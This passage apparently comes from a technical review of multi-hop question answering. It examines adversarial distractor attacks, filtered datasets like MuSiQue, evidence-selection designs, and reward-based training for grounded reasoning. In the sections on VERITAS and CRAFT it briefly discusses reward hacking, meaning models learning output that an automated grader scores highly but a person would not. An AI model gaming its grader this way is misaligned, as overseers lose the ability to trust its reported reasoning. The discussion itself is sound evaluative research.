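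However, all of these tests used paragraphs made by the same procedure, which leaves other clues that a paragraph is false. For example, the false copy of the Tata paragraph places its company in "Delhi, Maharashtra", but Delhi isn't in that state. A reader could learn to avoid answers from paragraphs with such mismatches without identifying Warrier's employer. The retrained one-hop reader made fewer errors, but they were of the same kind. When the attack still changed its answer from correct to wrong, the new answer overlapped a false paragraph 95.4% of the time, almost as often as before retraining.

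The evidence is better that learning the first hop helped the two-hop reader, which was given extra training to identify the bridge entity. A version retrained without that extra training, whose layers also differed somewhat, scored 37.37 on attacked questions, compared with 40.72 for the original and slightly below the one-hop reader. Removing the component that shifts attention from one part of the question to the next lowered the original's score only to 40.32. Most of the two-hop reader's advantage therefore seems to have come from learning to identify the bridge entity rather than from the part of its design that imitates hops.

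Ding and colleagues retrained two models to resist their attack, which adds a false sentence to every paragraph. They trained on either the original training set plus a quarter of the attacked versions, or the attacked versions alone.

| Training data | HotpotQA's first model, ordinary | HotpotQA's first model, attacked | DFGN, ordinary | DFGN, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.5 | 29.9 | 55.9 | 25.6 |
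| Original plus some attacked | 43.0 | 41.9 | 54.0 | 39.8 |
| Attacked only | 41.0 | 49.0 | 49.4 | 44.0 |

After training only on attacked questions, HotpotQA's first model scored eight points higher with the false sentences than without them. The model must have learned to use these sentences as clues. Better reasoning can't explain the difference, because the sentences contain nothing needed to answer the questions.

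Some of the false sentences reveal the answer. When a question asks which of two things is older or larger, Ding and colleagues' program uses the wrong one as the fake answer, so a model can learn to choose the other. The sentences added to yes-or-no questions also match the right answer. But comparison questions make up only 18.4% of the set. They could explain the whole eight-point difference only if the model scored about 43 points higher on them with the false sentences (8 / 0.184), so other clues probably contributed. For example, the fake answer is often close to the real one, such as 1999 instead of 1998, and a model could learn to look for something similar elsewhere in the text. DFGN still did worse with the false sentences than without them, so it seems to have made less use of these clues.

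Ding and colleagues tested the retrained models only on the attack used in training, so the models might still fail against AddDoc or a competing chain. They also reported only answer scores, although the original attack had lowered supporting-fact scores even more. Their results are therefore evidence that the retrained models resist one kind of false sentence, but not that their explanations are truer.

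### Learning to notice missing evidence

Trivedi and colleagues proposed training models to detect when evidence is missing. Their method turns each HotpotQA question into three versions. One lacks the first gold paragraph, another lacks the second, and the third has both but lacks a random distractor, so all three contain nine paragraphs. The model has to label each version as having sufficient or insufficient evidence to answer the question. It receives its usual score for the answer to the complete version only if all three labels are right, and zero otherwise, so a model that always predicts "sufficient" scores zero.

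Judging whether a text contains enough information to answer a question is hard for a model that uses facts separately. One example is the question "Which country became independent in the year the Cold War began?" If the sentence about the Cold War is missing, the model may instead use a sentence about another war, which began in 1950. It then finds the sentence about India's independence in 1947 and labels the text sufficient. A model that connects the two facts would detect that the years don't match.

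To measure how much the change helped, Trivedi and colleagues trained XLNet to do as well as possible through disconnected reasoning, without seeing both gold paragraphs together. It could reach an answer F1 of 59.8 on the original questions but only 40.7 on the transformed ones. This 19-point fall means the new test is harder to pass by disconnected reasoning, not that a model has started to reason better. All-or-nothing scoring would lower many models' scores anyway, but Trivedi and colleagues argue that this doesn't account for the fall.

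They also compared their method with AddDoc, this time scoring answers and supporting sentences together. A model could score 47 points through disconnected reasoning on the AddDoc questions, 36 on the transformed ones and 33 when they combined the two methods. The methods therefore block partly different shortcuts.

The transformed questions are also fairer to models that remember a fact from training. A model that already knows the capital of Hawaii still has to recognize that the Honolulu paragraph is missing. But passing doesn't prove that the model combined the facts sensibly, because disconnected reasoning can still earn points, for example by checking for each paragraph separately.

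### How MuSiQue blocks shortcuts

Trivedi and colleagues later built MuSiQue to require connected reasoning from the start. The procedure, which *ConRAG* (2026) also summarizes, has five main parts:

1. Collect single-hop questions from five datasets based on Wikipedia.
2. Join two questions if the answer to the first is a named entity that the second mentions. Repeat this to make questions of up to four hops.
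3. Hide the earlier answer in the later question and check whether a model can still answer it. If so, discard the combination.
4. Supply 20 paragraphs, including distractors that are hard to tell from the evidence.
5. For a stricter version of the dataset, pair each question with an unanswerable twin that lacks some of the needed evidence.

One of the resulting questions is "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" The last hop is to find the currency of the place where he died. If a model can do this with the place's name hidden, it doesn't need the earlier hops, and the third step removes the question. HotpotQA had no such check, which is why many of its questions can be answered without the first hop.

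A model that reads one paragraph at a time scored 30 F1 points lower on MuSiQue than on earlier data, so the filters removed many shortcuts. But they can remove only shortcuts that the filtering model can use. A later model may have memorized the answer to the whole question or may use a shortcut that the older one couldn't. In the *REALHOP* tests, three models from 2026 usually still answered MuSiQue questions correctly when the evidence for one hop was removed.

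Newer training sets are filtered and also include misleading chains. *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) describes 6,000 multi-hop training questions, two-thirds of them from MuSiQue. A filter removes questions that can be answered from one piece of evidence. A large language model then writes distractors that share entities, relations or answer types with the true chain but lead to a wrong conclusion. The researchers discard any distractor that contains the right answer or makes the question ambiguous. These distractors are more varied than Ding and colleagues' repeated sentence, so they should be harder to recognize by their form.

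*LongTraceRL* (2026) creates new questions by following random paths of links through Wikipedia, and takes its distractors from AI agents' searches. It instructs a language model to write questions that require every entity on the path and allow no shortcuts. The model may not follow these instructions, so they are weaker protection than a filter. Confirming that a question needs every hop would still require removing the evidence for each hop and testing whether models fail.

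### Choosing the evidence before answering

Another approach builds the explanation into the way the system works. In *HOP, UNION, GENERATE* (Zhao, Chiu and colleagues, 2023), the answer comes from a separate network that receives only the question and the sentences listed as evidence. The system, called HUG, first chooses a set of documents, then chooses sentences within each document, and finally writes an answer from those sentences. If x is the question, d the set of documents, z the chosen sentences and y the answer, the probability of the whole sequence is

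p(d, z, y | x) = p(d | x) × Π_i p(z_i | d_i, x) × p(y | z, x),

where z_i is the set of sentences chosen from document d_i. The last term contains z but not the rest of the text. For the island question, if HUG selects only the Laysan and Honolulu sentences, the network that writes the answer never sees a sentence about Guangzhou. DFGN doesn't have this protection.

HUG also learns to choose evidence without labels from crowd workers. Training raises the correct answer's total probability across the most promising sets of sentences. HUG reached an answer F1 of 73.5 and a sentence F1 of 72.5 on HotpotQA, but only 39.1 and 44.4 on MuSiQue. SAE, which was trained on evidence labels, did better on all four scores.

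The design guarantees that unselected text can't directly affect the answer, but it can still affect the selection, because the network that chooses the sentences reads much more than it selects. A false sentence could cause it to leave out a true one. It might also pick the Laysan sentence just because it matches "808 nmi northwest". The final list records which sentences reached the answer stage, but not why they were chosen or how the answer network combined them.

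Zhao and colleagues found evidence of this problem when they compared HUG with a version that scores each document independently, so that the content of one can't influence the choice of another. On bridge questions, this version's sentence F1 was much lower than HUG's (55.2 versus 71.0), but its answer F1 was only slightly lower (71.6 versus 75.7). In one of their examples, the question is which two rivers meet in the town where Copsi, an earl of Northumbria, went to live. The paragraph on York names the Ouse and the Foss. An answer network given only this paragraph could answer correctly without any evidence that Copsi lived in York.

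The answer network can also ignore the selected sentences and use what it learned in training. Zhao and colleagues found that many questions in MultiRC, another reading dataset, could be answered with common sense alone. When they replaced HUG's answer-writing network with one that classifies the answer options, the sentence F1 on MultiRC fell from 48.4 to 20.0. If a network can answer without evidence, training on correct answers does little to make the system choose the right evidence.

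In *Ask to Understand*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2022) tested both resistance to false text and the usefulness of explanations. They added a component to DFGN that writes a sub-question for each hop, and trained it together with the part that answers. AddDoc lowered DFGN's EM score by 7.6 points (from 55.66 to 48.08) on its own, but by only 5.5 points (from 57.79 to 52.34) with the added component.

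Sixteen volunteers also tried to pick the correct reasoning chain from four options for each of eight questions. Those who saw the model's sub-questions were right 85.9% of the time, compared with 65.6% for those who saw the supporting facts. But the second sub-question often names the bridge entity. For a question about when Kristine Moore Gebbie's university was founded, the second sub-question in the training data names Flinders University, so a volunteer could look for the chain containing that name. The two parts of the model share a network that reads the text, but the sub-questions don't feed into the answer. The study is good evidence that the sub-questions help people find the right chain, but not that the model followed it.

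### Rewarding grounded reasoning

Training can also reward both a language model's written steps and its answers. The usual method is reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts and makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) applied it to Search-R1, a model that alternates between writing thoughts and searching for text. They found that when only correct answers were rewarded, the model's thoughts often ignored or misused the text it had just found.

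Their version, VERITAS, adds a small reward when a thought uses the retrieved text properly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled thousands of examples, and a smaller model trained on those labels assigns the reward. The table shows average results over seven datasets, four of them multi-hop. The grounding score is the percentage of thoughts judged to use the retrieved text properly.

| What the training rewarded | EM | Grounding score |
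|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 43.1 | 60.8 |
| Correct answers and correct format | 43.6 | 36.3 |
| Correct answers and, after a delay, grounded thoughts | 44.7 | 69.7 |
| Correct answers and grounded thoughts from the start | 43.3 | 76.6 |

Accuracy hardly changed between the first two rows, but the grounding score fell by more than 24 points. The model rewarded for format often went straight from one search to the next, with no discussion of the results.

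Zhou and colleagues describe the last row as reward hacking, in which a model learns to maximize a reward at the expense of what its designers wanted. Their evidence is that this model was less accurate than the delayed version. But it was at least as accurate as the model rewarded only for correct answers, so these scores are weak evidence of hacking.

A greater concern is that the same small model assigned both the training reward and the final grounding scores. One of the researchers had agreed with its judgements on 91 of 100 examples, but those examples predated the new training, and a model can learn to produce output that a grader scores highly but a person wouldn't. The gains were also uneven. With the delayed reward, the grounding score rose from 61.4 to 71.8 on HotpotQA but only from 34.9 to 35.4 on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

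Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, studied the stage after the search, when the model already has its documents. Their method, CRAFT, trains a model to write a plan, list the documents it will use, reason from them and then answer. The reward is a weighted sum of four parts:

- Format: whether the response has all the required sections in order.
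- Documents: 1 for exactly the gold documents, 0.5 for a list that includes at least one of them, and 0 otherwise.
- Answer: 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise.
- Reasoning: the share of four checks passed. A language model judges whether the reasoning follows the plan, cites only the listed documents, makes claims that those documents support, and leads to the answer.

They trained models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. The smallest model could barely answer any questions in this format, even after training. The table gives percentages for the largest model, Qwen2.5-7B. The grounding score is the share of responses that the judge considered consistent overall.

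| Dataset | EM before | EM after | Grounding before | Grounding after | Grounding after, without the judge's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 35.8 | 53.1 | 58.5 | 83.9 | 82.0 |
| HotpotQA | 56.5 | 64.1 | 83.3 | 96.3 | 94.8 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 57.9 | 78.2 | 76.9 | 96.8 | 94.7 |

Training made the model more accurate and its reasoning better grounded. Most of the improvement came from training with only the rewards for format, documents and answers. Adding the reward for reasoning raised the grounding score by only about two points.

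The same judge model assigned the rewards and the final scores, as in VERITAS, but Liu and colleagues did test it on responses from the trained model. Two people assessed 500 responses to MuSiQue questions, and the judge agreed with them on 93% of the checks. However, most responses were good, which makes high agreement easier to reach. The judge passed about 21% of the checks that people marked as failed, so the true share of well-grounded responses may be somewhat lower than the table shows.

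Both studies call their grounding scores "faithfulness", but the scores measure whether the written steps agree with the documents and with one another. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this agreement doesn't establish how the model reached its answer.

Liu and colleagues also trained the same model to give only an answer, which offers some indirect evidence about whether the written steps matter. This version scored 50.0 on MuSiQue and 59.8 on HotpotQA, only three or four points below the version that wrote out its plan and reasoning. On 2WikiMultiHopQA it scored 60.3, almost 18 points lower. Writing the steps therefore seems to help a great deal on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but the model could usually do without them on the other two datasets. Even when the steps help, some of them may have no effect on the answer.

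A more direct test would change one step in the trained model's reasoning and check whether the later steps and the answer change with it. Adding a competing chain to the documents would also test whether the model resists misleading text. The main experiments on CRAFT and VERITAS include neither test, so the two methods' higher scores are evidence of better answers and better-supported text, but not of greater robustness or more faithful explanations.
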